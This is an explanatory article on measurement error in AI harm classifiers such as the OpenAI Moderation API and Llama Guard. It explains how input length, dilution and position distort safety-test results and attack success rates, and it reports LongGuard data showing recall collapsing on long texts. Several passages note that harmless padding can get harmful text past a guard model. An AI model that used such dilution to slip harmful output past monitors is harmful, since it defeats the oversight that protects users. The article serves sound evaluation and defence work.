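# Why automatic harm classifiers give unreliable labels when the length or structure of the input changes

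## What harm classifiers do and how safety tests use them

A harm classifier is a model or online service that labels a text as safe or unsafe. Many papers call it a guardrail, a guard model or a moderation model. Website operators and AI companies use harm classifiers to screen users' posts and chatbots' answers. Safety researchers use them to decide whether a language model's responses in an experiment count as harmful, because having people read every response would be slow and expensive. The researchers send many requests to the target model (the model being tested), pass every response to the classifier, and report the share that it flags as unsafe.

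Results obtained this way depend on the classifier's accuracy, which can change when the responses change in length or layout. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a target model behaves differently when harmless text surrounds a harmful passage. In the first condition, the model translates one paragraph of instructions for making a weapon into German. In the second, it translates the same paragraph placed in the middle of nine harmless ones. The classifier flags the short translation and passes the long one. The results show harm falling as harmless text is added, even though the model wrote the same dangerous German paragraph both times. The classifier could also make the opposite error, because a longer text contains more words that might trigger a false alarm. This example is invented, but at least one translation study has replaced its classifier labels with labels from human annotators.

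The chance of such an error depends partly on how the classifier assigns labels, which the OpenAI Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard do quite differently.

### The OpenAI Moderation API

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the original design, which replaces the last layer of a small GPT-type language model with eight small networks, one for each category of harm. Five categories are broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three cover severe cases such as sexual content involving minors. The shared model processes a text, and each small network turns the result into a single score for the whole text in its own category.

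The team drew much of its training data from OpenAI's own traffic because public datasets had worked poorly. The traffic examples were usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in public datasets, and they contained few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. A model trained only on public data scored 0.417 (1 is perfect) on hateful content in that traffic. The score rose to 0.843 after the team added synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples of the traffic. The two kinds of text differ in more than length, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone, but it suggests that a classifier may be unreliable on text unlike its training data.

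Markov and colleagues also gradually deleted words from their training texts until the model's score dropped below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16, and the team estimated that about 97% of the key fragments it found this way were truly unsafe. A short harmful phrase was therefore usually enough to produce a high score. This is some evidence that a classifier could catch one harmful paragraph in a long text, but the team never tested adding harmless words, and its original texts were already short. Human testers separately found that the model relied on a cue unrelated to harm. It gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

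OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which OpenAI built on GPT-4o. As of May 2026, it was the only dated version on OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page. It accepts images as well as text and covers thirteen categories, including "illicit", for advice on how to commit wrongdoing. The older model lacked this category, which matters because many safety tests ask a target model for such advice. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data only in outline, as a mixture of public, partner and user data with expert annotation and synthetic text, and gives no figures for text length.

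For each text, OpenAI's Moderation API returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category, plus one overall flag. It sets each category flag by comparing the score with a cut-off. In the sample output in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. The guide doesn't list the cut-offs, but they are evidently not all 0.5. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a user reported that the service had flagged a harmless Portuguese message for violence at a score of 0.356. The user decided to block only messages that scored above 0.5. Researchers can also set their own cut-offs, so two studies that name the Moderation API may have used different ones.

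The cut-off also determines which labels a small change in score can flip. If extra text lowers the score slightly, a passage that was just above the cut-off is no longer flagged, while one that scored 0.95 still is. OpenAI has calibrated the scores, meaning it has adjusted them to reflect the probability that a text violates the policy. But scores calibrated on a broad collection of texts may still be inaccurate for an unusual subset, such as long documents with one harmful paragraph.

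OpenAI used to say more about long text than it does now. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, reports that OpenAI specified 2,000 characters as the optimal chunk length. The reason is given in mlteam-ai's *Moderation*, a tutorial that appears to reproduce OpenAI's older guide, which warns that accuracy may be lower on longer texts and that callers should split them. Both the warning and the number seem to belong to the previous, text-only model. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of hate-speech detection on German newspaper comments, used the June 2024 version and gives its maximum input as 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), many times the length OpenAI considered optimal.

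OpenAI's current guide gives no advice on text length, and its other pages on the model state no maximum. They do list rate limits, from 10,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute depending on the customer's tier, but these concern traffic, not accuracy. In another forum thread, *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, a user recalled in 2024 that earlier documentation had described the service splitting long texts internally and reporting the highest score. If it still works this way, adding harmless paragraphs after a harmful one should barely lower the score, but the score might fall more if the service reads the whole text at once. OpenAI's pages do not specify which method the current model uses.

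### Llama Guard

Llama Guard is itself a language model, and its verdict is a piece of generated text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned the first version from Llama 2, using the model with 7 billion parameters. For every verdict the classifier reads an instruction with four parts:

- a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what is and is not acceptable in each
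- the task, which is to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the conversation
- the format of the answer.

It then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Both words are single tokens, so a researcher can also use the probability the model assigns to the first token as a score.

The list of hazards is part of the input, so the same response can be safe under one list and unsafe under another. Inan and colleagues trained for this by deleting the violated categories from the list in some examples and changing the correct answer to "safe".

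The Llama Guard dataset held 13,997 prompts and responses, three quarters of it for training. Meta's researchers took the first user message from conversations that Anthropic had collected, generated answers with a Llama model, and asked the company's in-house red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour) to label the results. Each example was therefore a single request and answer. A training sequence held 4,096 tokens, including the instruction and the list of hazards. The classifier was designed to accept conversations with many turns, but this dataset contained none.

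Later versions of Llama Guard are larger. Llama Guard 3 uses fourteen hazard categories, most of them from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. It has 12 billion parameters and also reads images. Meta trained it on the data from the Llama Guard 3 models plus new multilingual and multi-image examples, according to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the hosting company DeepInfra's copy of Meta's model card. People labelled the data, and text-only examples outnumber the rest by about three to one, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

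These versions accept far longer inputs than the first one was trained on. Third-party listings give the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, as about 131,000 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 (AI Viewer's *Llama Guard 3 8B*) and about 164,000 for Llama Guard 4 (PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B*). Llama Guard 4 can therefore process a 50,000-token response without cutting it off, but only a test can show whether it would detect one harmful paragraph in that response.

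### Prompts, responses and pairs

A classifier can screen a prompt before the target model answers, score a response alone, or score a response together with its prompt. These tasks can produce different labels for the same exchange. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant who suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe, but the response is unsafe because it involves criminal planning. The meaning of a response can also depend on its prompt. A list of substances and quantities may look like a shopping list unless it is read with the user's request for the ingredients of an explosive.

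The standalone Moderation API scores only the text the caller submits, so a researcher who submits only responses gets a judgement that doesn't take the request into account. OpenAI also offers moderation as part of a generation request, and then returns separate results for the input and the output. OpenAI cautions that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Llama Guard usually receives both the request and the response. For example, the software wrapper described in Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* gives Llama Guard 3 the user's prompt and, if the caller supplies a response, has it classify the whole exchange.

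In the translation experiment, a classifier that scores the prompt and response together receives the weapon paragraph and the nine harmless paragraphs twice, once in the source text and once in German. If the target model refuses, the weapon paragraph is still in the prompt, and a classifier that fails to distinguish the user's text from the model's could flag the refusal. A classifier that scores the response alone avoids this problem but loses the context. Reports of an experiment should state which text the classifier received, since "we used Llama Guard" doesn't specify this.

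### Other evaluators

An evaluator is the person or tool that judges whether a response is harmful. Researchers use harm classifiers, human annotators, or lists of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". With a list, any response that contains none of the phrases counts as harmful. Papers on red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that elicit harmful output, use different evaluators.

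The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024 with their benchmark of harmful requests. It takes a response and a description of the requested behaviour, and outputs "yes" if the response carries out that behaviour and "no" if it doesn't. This is a narrower test than whether the text is unsafe in general.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for grading. OpenAI grades its own models' safety this way, for example in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a related type, the policy-reading classifier, which takes a policy written by the user and reasons step by step about a text before labelling it. This makes it easy to change the definition of harm, but OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained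 on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

### Measuring a classifier's errors

Researchers measure a classifier's errors by comparing its labels with manual labels, which they treat as correct even though annotators sometimes disagree. The made-up counts below describe 200 responses from a target model under attack, of which 50 are truly harmful.

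| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| All responses | 55 | 145 | 200 |

Unsafe recall is the share of truly harmful texts that the classifier flags. In this example it flags 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts it misses, which is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly harmless texts that it flags, which is 15 of 150, or 10%.

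Attack success rate is the fraction of attempts to elicit harmful output that the evaluator counts as successful. This classifier counts 55 of 200 attempts as successful, a rate of 27.5%, while the rate from the manual labels is 25%. The rates are close because the classifier's ten misses largely offset its fifteen false alarms, so similar rates are poor evidence that the individual labels are right.

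Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 87.5% in the table, but it becomes nearly useless when harm is rare. Markov and colleagues found hateful content involving threats in only 0.017% of sampled user prompts. A classifier that passed every prompt would be right about that category more than 99.98% of the time, but its unsafe recall would be zero. Many papers therefore report measures based on recall and precision. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (40 of 55 in the table). F1 combines recall and precision at one cut-off, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises them over all cut-offs. The 0.417 and 0.843 above are AUPRC values.

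Scores on these measures vary a lot with the category and the test set. On public data, OpenAI's current model reaches an AUPRC of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The first Llama Guard scored 0.953 on Meta's own test set of responses and 0.847 on a set of prompts from OpenAI. Meta acknowledges in the model card for Llama Guard 3 (copied in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*) that each classifier follows its own policy and tends to do best on data that follow the same policy. In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) merged several datasets into one benchmark and found an average F1 on prompts of 0.64 for OpenAI's classifier and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Both scored below 0.60 on responses, which are what most safety experiments use a classifier to judge. The benchmark includes many borderline cases and label schemes that neither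 tool was built for, so these figures probably understate how well the two detect obvious harm.

An AUPRC summarizes performance across every cut-off, so it does not give the unsafe recall at the cut-off an experimenter uses. OpenAI also does not split its figures by text length.

### Live filters and measuring instruments

Markov and colleagues expected classifiers like theirs to be used both for moderating language models and for evaluating them. The two uses tolerate different errors. The operator of a live filter worries about how much harm gets through and how many innocent users it blocks, and can have people catch its mistakes. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. *Lost in Moderation* reports that Jigsaw, the company behind the rival Perspective API, also discourages full automation and recommends human oversight. In a safety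 experiment, the flag often goes straight into the results unchecked, and the researcher most needs the error rates to stay the same across conditions. A filter that does somewhat worse on long texts can still be good enough for an operator, but it can spoil a researcher's comparison of long texts with short ones.

Harm measurements are distorted when a classifier mislabels the outputs of an experiment, but tests of classifiers used as live filters still provide evidence about this problem. Padding that gets a harmful text past Llama Guard as a filter can also cause Llama Guard to miss that text when scoring an experiment. The failure rates may differ, though, because an attacker searches for the padding that works best, while the padding in a target model's translation of a long document isn't chosen to evade the classifier.

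## How a classifier's errors can create or hide an effect

An attribute of the input, such as its length, can change how harmful the target model's responses are. For instance, a long prompt might make the model less likely to refuse. The attribute can also change the length, mix or order of the responses, which changes how often the classifier makes mistakes. Researchers usually want to know about the first effect, but the share of responses that the classifier flags combines the two.

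In the translation example, the target model wrote the same German weapon instructions in both conditions, so the measured fall in harm came entirely from the classifier's errors. That classifier handled long texts badly. A change in the mix of responses can cause a similar error even if length doesn't affect the classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of hateful responses and 60% of responses that give criminal advice. If short inputs elicit the two kinds equally often, it catches 77.5% of the harmful responses. If long inputs elicit four responses with criminal advice for every hateful one, it catches only 67%.

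Random assignment doesn't stop a classifier's errors from creating or hiding an effect. Assigning requests at random to the short and long conditions should make the two sets of requests similar on average, but the classifier scores the responses, which the change in length has already altered. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, a guide to causal diagrams, calls measurement error "directed" when one variable influences the measurement of another.

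### The measured-rate formula

Let p be the true harmful rate, R the classifier's unsafe recall, F its false-positive rate, and q the measured rate, which is the share of responses it flags. The flagged responses consist of the harmful ones that the classifier catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

q = R·p + F·(1 − p)

For the classifier that flagged 55 of 200 responses (R = 0.80, F = 0.10, p = 0.25), this gives 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.275, or 27.5%.

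The formula can also be written as q = F + (R − F)·p, a straight line on which q rises only from F to R as p rises from 0 to 1. The same classifier would report 10% harm for a target model that never produced harmful output and 80% for one that always did. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this line in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. They show that a single judge overstates low true rates and understates high ones. The two biases cancel when p equals F ÷ (F + 1 − R), which is one third for the classifier above. A researcher who knows R and F can solve the formula for p.

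### Constant errors shrink a difference

If R and F are the same in both conditions, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by R − F. With R = 0.80 and F = 0.10, the factor is 0.70. A true rise in harm from 25% to 45% then appears as a rise from 27.5% to 41.5%, which is 14 points instead of 20. The measured difference has the right direction as long as R is larger than F, meaning the classifier flags harmful texts more often than harmless ones. If the true rates are equal, the measured rates are equal too, apart from chance. The main drawback is lower statistical power, since the researcher needs about twice as many responses to detect the smaller gap.

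The result has long been known in public health, where surveys misclassify some sick people as healthy and some healthy people as sick. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson credited it to Rubin and co-workers.

Classification errors affect the ratio of two rates differently from the difference between them. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) considers drug trials that sort patients into responders and non-responders. In its hypothetical trial, 80% of patients truly respond to the drug and 40% to the control. If the test produces no false positives but misses half of the true responders in each group, the measured rates fall to 40% and 20%, which halves the difference but leaves the ratio at 2. False positives do distort the ratio, most of all when the true rate is low.

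A reanalysis of a sildenafil trial shows how much a test's errors can distort the ratio between two groups. The test counted 48% of the men on the drug and 14% of those on placebo as having normal function, but its false-positive rate was 12%. After correction, the rates were 43% and 2%. The difference grew modestly, from 34 points to 41, while the ratio rose from about 3.5 to nearly 19. The correction assumes that the test was equally accurate in both groups. For safety research, this suggests caution about claims that one model is "three times as harmful" as another when both rarely produce harm.

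### Differential error can invent, erase or reverse one

Differential error means that R, F or both differ between the conditions. The measured difference then has a part for each route. With subscript 1 for the original condition and 2 for the changed one:

q₂ − q₁ = (R₁ − F₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (R₂ − R₁)·p₂ + (F₂ − F₁)(1 − p₂)

The term containing p₂ − p₁ is the true change in harm, shrunk as before. The other two terms come from the change in the classifier's error rates, and they remain even if the target model behaves identically in both conditions.

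The table below applies the formula to an invented classifier that catches 90% of harmful responses to short inputs but only 50% of those to long ones. Its false-positive rate also falls, from 5% to 2%. Both rates would fall if the extra text lowered every score.

| | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall (R) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate (F) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| No real change: true harmful rate (p) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
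| No real change: measured rate (q) | 0.390 | 0.212 |
| Real rise: true harmful rate (p) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Real rise: measured rate (q) | 0.305 | 0.284 |

Suppose 40% of responses are harmful whatever the length of the input. For short inputs, the classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, so the measured rate of harm is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.39. For long inputs, recall falls to 0.50 and the false-positive rate to 0.02, so the measured rate is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.212. A researcher would wrongly conclude that longer inputs nearly halve the rate of harmful responses. Of the 17.8-point drop, 16 points come from the lower recall and 1.8 from the lower false-positive rate.

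Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the gap in the classifier's labels, rather than the gap in actual harm. With 1,000 responses in each condition, a standard significance test would nearly rule out chance as the explanation for the gap, and that result would be correct because the labels really do differ between conditions.

In the case with a real rise, longer inputs increase the target model's true rate of harmful responses from 30% to 55%, but the measured rate falls slightly, from 30.5% to 28.4%. The true change adds about 21 points to the measured rate after shrinkage, and the change in the classifier's errors subtracts about 23. If the true rate for long inputs were just over 59%, the two effects would cancel exactly, and the researcher would report that length made no difference.

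Classifier errors can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 10% of both short and long responses are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones, but its false-positive rate is 5% on short responses and 15% on long ones. The measured harm rate is then 13.5% for short responses and 22.5% for long ones, even though the true rate is the same. Changes in the false-positive rate matter most when harm is rare, as in this example or in an experiment on a model that refuses nearly everything, because most of the responses are harmless. Changes in recall matter more when harm is common, such as when an attack has made a model comply with most harmful requests.

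### Why overall accuracy doesn't reveal the fault

Researchers often defend their labels by checking a sample against manual labels and reporting one accuracy figure. In the example with no real change, suppose a team checks 1,000 responses from each condition. The classifier labels 930 of the short-input responses and 788 of the long-input ones correctly. Pooled across both conditions, its accuracy is 85.9% and its precision is 93%. Both figures look respectable, and a reader couldn't tell from them that the experiment's finding is false.

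Calculating accuracy separately for each condition would expose the problem here (93% against 79%), but that doesn't always work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with a true success rate of 50% on each of two AI systems. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but the success rates it measures average 46% on one and 60% on the other. Those figures imply a recall of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The measured rates differ because the judge flags the second system's outputs much more readily, whether or not the attack succeeded.

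*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) explains that the error in a comparison between two conditions is the difference between the classifier's signed biases in them. The signed bias is the measured rate of harm minus the true rate, or F·(1 − p) − (1 − R)·p, where F is the false-alarm rate, R is the share of harmful texts the classifier catches, and p is the true rate. A mediocre classifier can therefore measure a difference correctly if its bias is the same in both conditions, and a good classifier can get it wrong if its bias changes. Crayton credits the general result to epidemiologists and statisticians of the 1950s and 1970s and notes that evaluations of language models rarely report it.

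Crayton also tested an automatic scorer on six language models' responses to 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The scorer labelled each response according to whether it made an unsupported claim about the invented subject, and a separate language model supplied the reference labels. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one type of prompt to 33.3% for another.

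On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt, according to the scorer's labels. With the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points, and its confidence interval included zero. If the reference labels are right, most of the apparent effect was scoring error. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and one barely changed in size. A statistical test on the balanced sample, which had only 48 responses per prompt, could not rule out equal false-positive rates. This is a single case about false claims, not harmful content, and no person checked the labels, but it shows that a scorer with a high F1 can badly overstate a difference.

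### Perspective API labels and the Civil Comments data

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023), a paper from communication research, reports a much larger test with manual labels. It uses 448,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of readers' comments from English-language news sites. Human annotators had recorded whether each comment was toxic and whether it disclosed an aspect of personal identity, such as race or ethnicity. Up to ten people labelled most comments, and the team used the majority view. The data also included the number of likes each comment received.

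In November 2022 the team ran the same comments through Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. It did well by the usual standards, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. But it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed racial or ethnic identity. The correlation between its errors and identity disclosure was only 0.121.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues then fitted two logistic regressions, each once with the manual labels and once with Perspective's:

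- One predicted whether a comment disclosed identity from its likes, its toxicity and the interaction of the two. With Perspective's labels, the regression estimated the direct relationship between likes and disclosure poorly, so that a researcher might wrongly dismiss it.
- The other predicted toxicity from likes, identity disclosure and their interaction. Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of likes on toxicity, while the manual labels showed no detectable effect.

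The regression that predicts toxicity has the same structure as a safety experiment, because the classifier's label is the outcome in both. Here identity disclosure changes the classifier's error rate, as input length would in a safety experiment. The false effect was small, and in a sample of 448,000 even a slight bias can look statistically significant. But the manual labels did not support the effect, and the error could not have been predicted from the 92% accuracy or the F1 score.

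TeBlunthuis and colleagues also show that classifier errors can exaggerate or reverse an effect, contrary to the common belief that they only make results more cautious. Constant errors shrink effects in a simple comparison of two groups, but they can exaggerate an effect in a logistic regression or a regression with several explanatory variables. Systematic errors can push an estimate in any direction. In one of the team's simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome under study, and the estimated effect had the opposite sign to the true one. A researcher who fits a regression on length, topic and model together therefore can't assume that the true effect is at least as large as the uncorrected estimate.

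The team's review of 48 studies that used trained text classifiers suggests that few researchers account for misclassification. About 85% of the studies reported measures such as precision or recall, 19% mentioned that misclassification might affect their results, and one corrected for it. The studies date from 2013 to 2021, so they may not reflect current practice.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how often automatic labels change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models, then tested 2,361 hypotheses. Many concerned differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labels from the strongest models led to a different conclusion from the human labels in about 31% of cases, and labels from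 small models did so in about half. Errors in the models' labels hid real differences more often than they created false ones, and sometimes reversed the direction of a difference.

High labelling accuracy reduced this risk but did not eliminate it. The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close a result was to the threshold of statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70%. Random labelling noise can also change whether these borderline results are significant, so the 31% does not measure differential error alone. Conclusions about large effects were more reliable, which is somewhat reassuring for safety experiments that report large differences. But a false effect as large as the one in the table would also be far from the threshold.

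### Measurement validity in safety comparisons

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft apply this reasoning to red-teaming. They treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack would produce undesirable behaviour in a system. They set two conditions for comparing these rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Some red-teaming papers compare the success of a single attempt with the success of the best of several hundred, which is like comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately measures the probability it stands for.

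The argument depends on distinguishing the judge from the criterion for success. The criterion is the ruling an ideal expert would give under a precise definition of harm. The judge is the evaluator the experiment used in place of that expert. Readers want conclusions about the criterion, but the experiment produces the judge's verdicts. In the example of the two equally vulnerable systems, using the same judge for both does not make the comparison fair.

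Chouldechova and colleagues collect several cases in which this seems to have happened. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely for harm, but rarely made such mistakes with other models. Judges' errors can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add gibberish to a request, which may cause the target model to produce nonsense that a judge counts as a success. Huang and colleagues found that their judge flagged responses consisting only of a marker for unknown text or for the end of the output, and had to filter these out.

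The HarmBench team found that attack success rates fell as target models generated more tokens, and it recommended that researchers fix the number of tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues find it hard to see how extra text at the end of a harmful response could make it harmless, unless the model takes back what it said. They suspect that the judge's error rate varies with output length. They infer this from the pattern of results and did not measure the judge's errors at each length, but it is plausible. If they are right, fixing the number of tokens would keep this error from distorting comparisons between models. Researchers who want to study the effect of length can't do this, because they need to vary the length.

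A classifier may give a long document with one dangerous paragraph a lower harm score than the paragraph alone. Whether that is an error depends on the criterion for harm. If a response counts as harmful whenever it contains usable weapon instructions, harmless paragraphs around them change nothing, and a classifier that passes the long version has made an error. If the criterion concerns the character of the text as a whole, the lower score may be right. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that papers seldom state their criterion precisely, and without a precise criterion nobody can say how accurate the classifier is. An experiment on length must also apply the same criterion to short and long responses. Otherwise the comparison lacks conceptual coherence, even if the classifier makes no errors.

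Their criticism applies to comparisons of rates. Red-teamers who only want to show that a system can produce a dangerous output need just one example, and once a person has confirmed it, the classifier's error rates don't matter. For comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. In an experiment on input length, the equivalent is to report recall and false-positive rates for each length.

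The examples assumed that recall falls from 90% to 50%, but theory cannot show whether real classifiers' errors vary that much. A fall in recall creates a false difference equal to the fall multiplied by the true harmful rate. If 40% of responses are harmful, a 40-point fall creates a false difference of 16 points, while a 5-point fall creates one of only 2 points, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise in an experiment with a few hundred responses. To find out how much a real classifier's errors vary, researchers have to keep the harmful passage fixed, vary the text around it, and count how often the classifier's label changes.

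## Experiments that vary the length, share and position of harmful text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 harm classifiers with public weights, including Llama Guard 3 and 4. They placed short passages with known labels inside long Wikipedia text and counted how often each classifier still gave the right label. They did not test OpenAI's Moderation API, although some of their passages come from a dataset that OpenAI released with its older model.

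The passages come from 17 public safety benchmarks and are mostly short, with average lengths from 8 to about 270 words across benchmarks. Some are user prompts and others are model responses, which the classifier received together with the user's request. The team added harmless filler until each text reached one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. A 100-word passage takes up 39% of the shortest text and 0.3% of the longest. When the passage is harmful, this fraction is called the harmful share. Dilution is the drop in harmful share as more harmless text is added around an unchanged passage.

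Each passage sat at the start of the text, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The filler was either random or on a related topic. The team used a model that measures text similarity to find the related filler. To keep harmful material out of the filler, they cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of up to 2,048 characters and discarded every piece that any of a set of classifiers flagged. The benchmark has 30,400 texts. At each length, 2,200 of them contain an unsafe passage, so chance should move a recall figure by at most a few points.

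### How far unsafe recall fell

The table gives results for six of the classifiers. Its last row averages all 15 configurations that Chen and colleagues report. There are more configurations than classifiers because two Qwen3Guard models have a middle category, "controversial", which the team counted as unsafe in one configuration ("strict") and safe in another ("loose").

| | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 256 → 32,768 words |
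|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7.4% → 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20B) | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9% → 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.9% → 15.0% |
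| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% |
| Mean of 15 configurations | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 13.3% → 12.0% |

Average unsafe recall fell by 50 points between the shortest and longest texts. It had already fallen by 12 points at 1,024 words, a normal length for a long chatbot answer, and by 29 points at 4,096 words.

By contrast, safe recall, the share of harmless texts that a classifier passes, changed little on average. Chen and colleagues write that it fell by 1.3 points, but the rows of their results table average a *rise* of 1.3 points, so the minus sign in the text is probably a mistake. The change varied between classifiers. The false-positive rates of both Llama Guards fell to under 2%, as they would if the filler lowered the scores of harmful and harmless passages alike.

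These error rates are enough to produce a large false effect of length. Suppose 40% of a target model's responses are harmful at every length. With the rates in the table, Llama Guard 3 would label 31% of them harmful at 256 words, 18% at 1,024 and 7% at 32,768. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the smaller of OpenAI's two policy-reading classifiers, would label 45% harmful at 256 words and 44% at 4,096. Both figures are too high, but a comparison between the two lengths would be nearly right. The figures would differ in a real experiment because the recall values mix prompts with responses and cover many kinds of harm.

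Chen and colleagues describe the fall in unsafe recall as monotonic (never reversing), which is true of the average but not of every classifier. Recall for NVIDIA's Nemotron Guard V2 rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768, too large a change to be due to chance. Recall for its successor, V3, rose from 14.1% to 16.9% over the last doubling in length, and Llama Guard 4's rose by only 0.3 points. A researcher who compares two long conditions therefore can't assume that the classifier misses more in the longer one.

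The benchmark also relies on the assumption that an unsafe passage keeps its label however much harmless text surrounds it. Some of the lost recall on very long texts could therefore reflect a difference between the classifier's criterion for harm and the benchmark's, especially where the passage is only a hateful or sexual remark. This explains the losses at 1,024 words less convincingly, because a 100-word passage is still about a tenth of the text.

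### Outputs without a readable verdict

At the longest length, some classifiers also failed to give a verdict that the scoring software could read. This happened in 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs, 36.0% of Nemotron Guard V3's, 7.5% of Nemotron Guard V2's and 6.5% of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's. The rate was below 1% for every other classifier.

Chen and colleagues scored each unreadable output as wrong, so it counted as a miss if the passage was unsafe and as a false alarm if the passage was safe. They attribute the sharp falls in safe recall to this rule, and it probably explains most of the rise in WildGuard's false-positive rate from 16% to 43%. The rule may also exaggerate GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's decline. Its unreadable outputs would account for about 11 of the 15 points of recall it lost if they all came from unsafe texts, but the researchers don't report how many did.

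In an experiment on a target model, the true labels are unknown, so a researcher can't apply the same rule. Software that searches the classifier's output for the word "unsafe" would treat an unreadable output as a safe verdict. WildGuard would then appear to find almost no harm in very long responses, and the results would not show that it had stopped working. Counting unreadable outputs separately for each condition would reveal the problem.

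### Separating dilution from length

In the main test, the longer texts also have a smaller harmful share, so either the added length or the smaller share could have lowered recall. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with 8,800 further texts, each made by repeating one unsafe passage to reach the required length, so that the harmful share stays at 100% as the length grows.

| | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
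|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Unsafe passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

The first row starts at 76.0% instead of 73.1% because these averages evidently exclude the two loose configurations. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of the failure. They attribute the 18-point loss to effects of length itself, such as texts too long for a model to read at once. Their measurements of attention inside six of the classifiers also suggest dilution.

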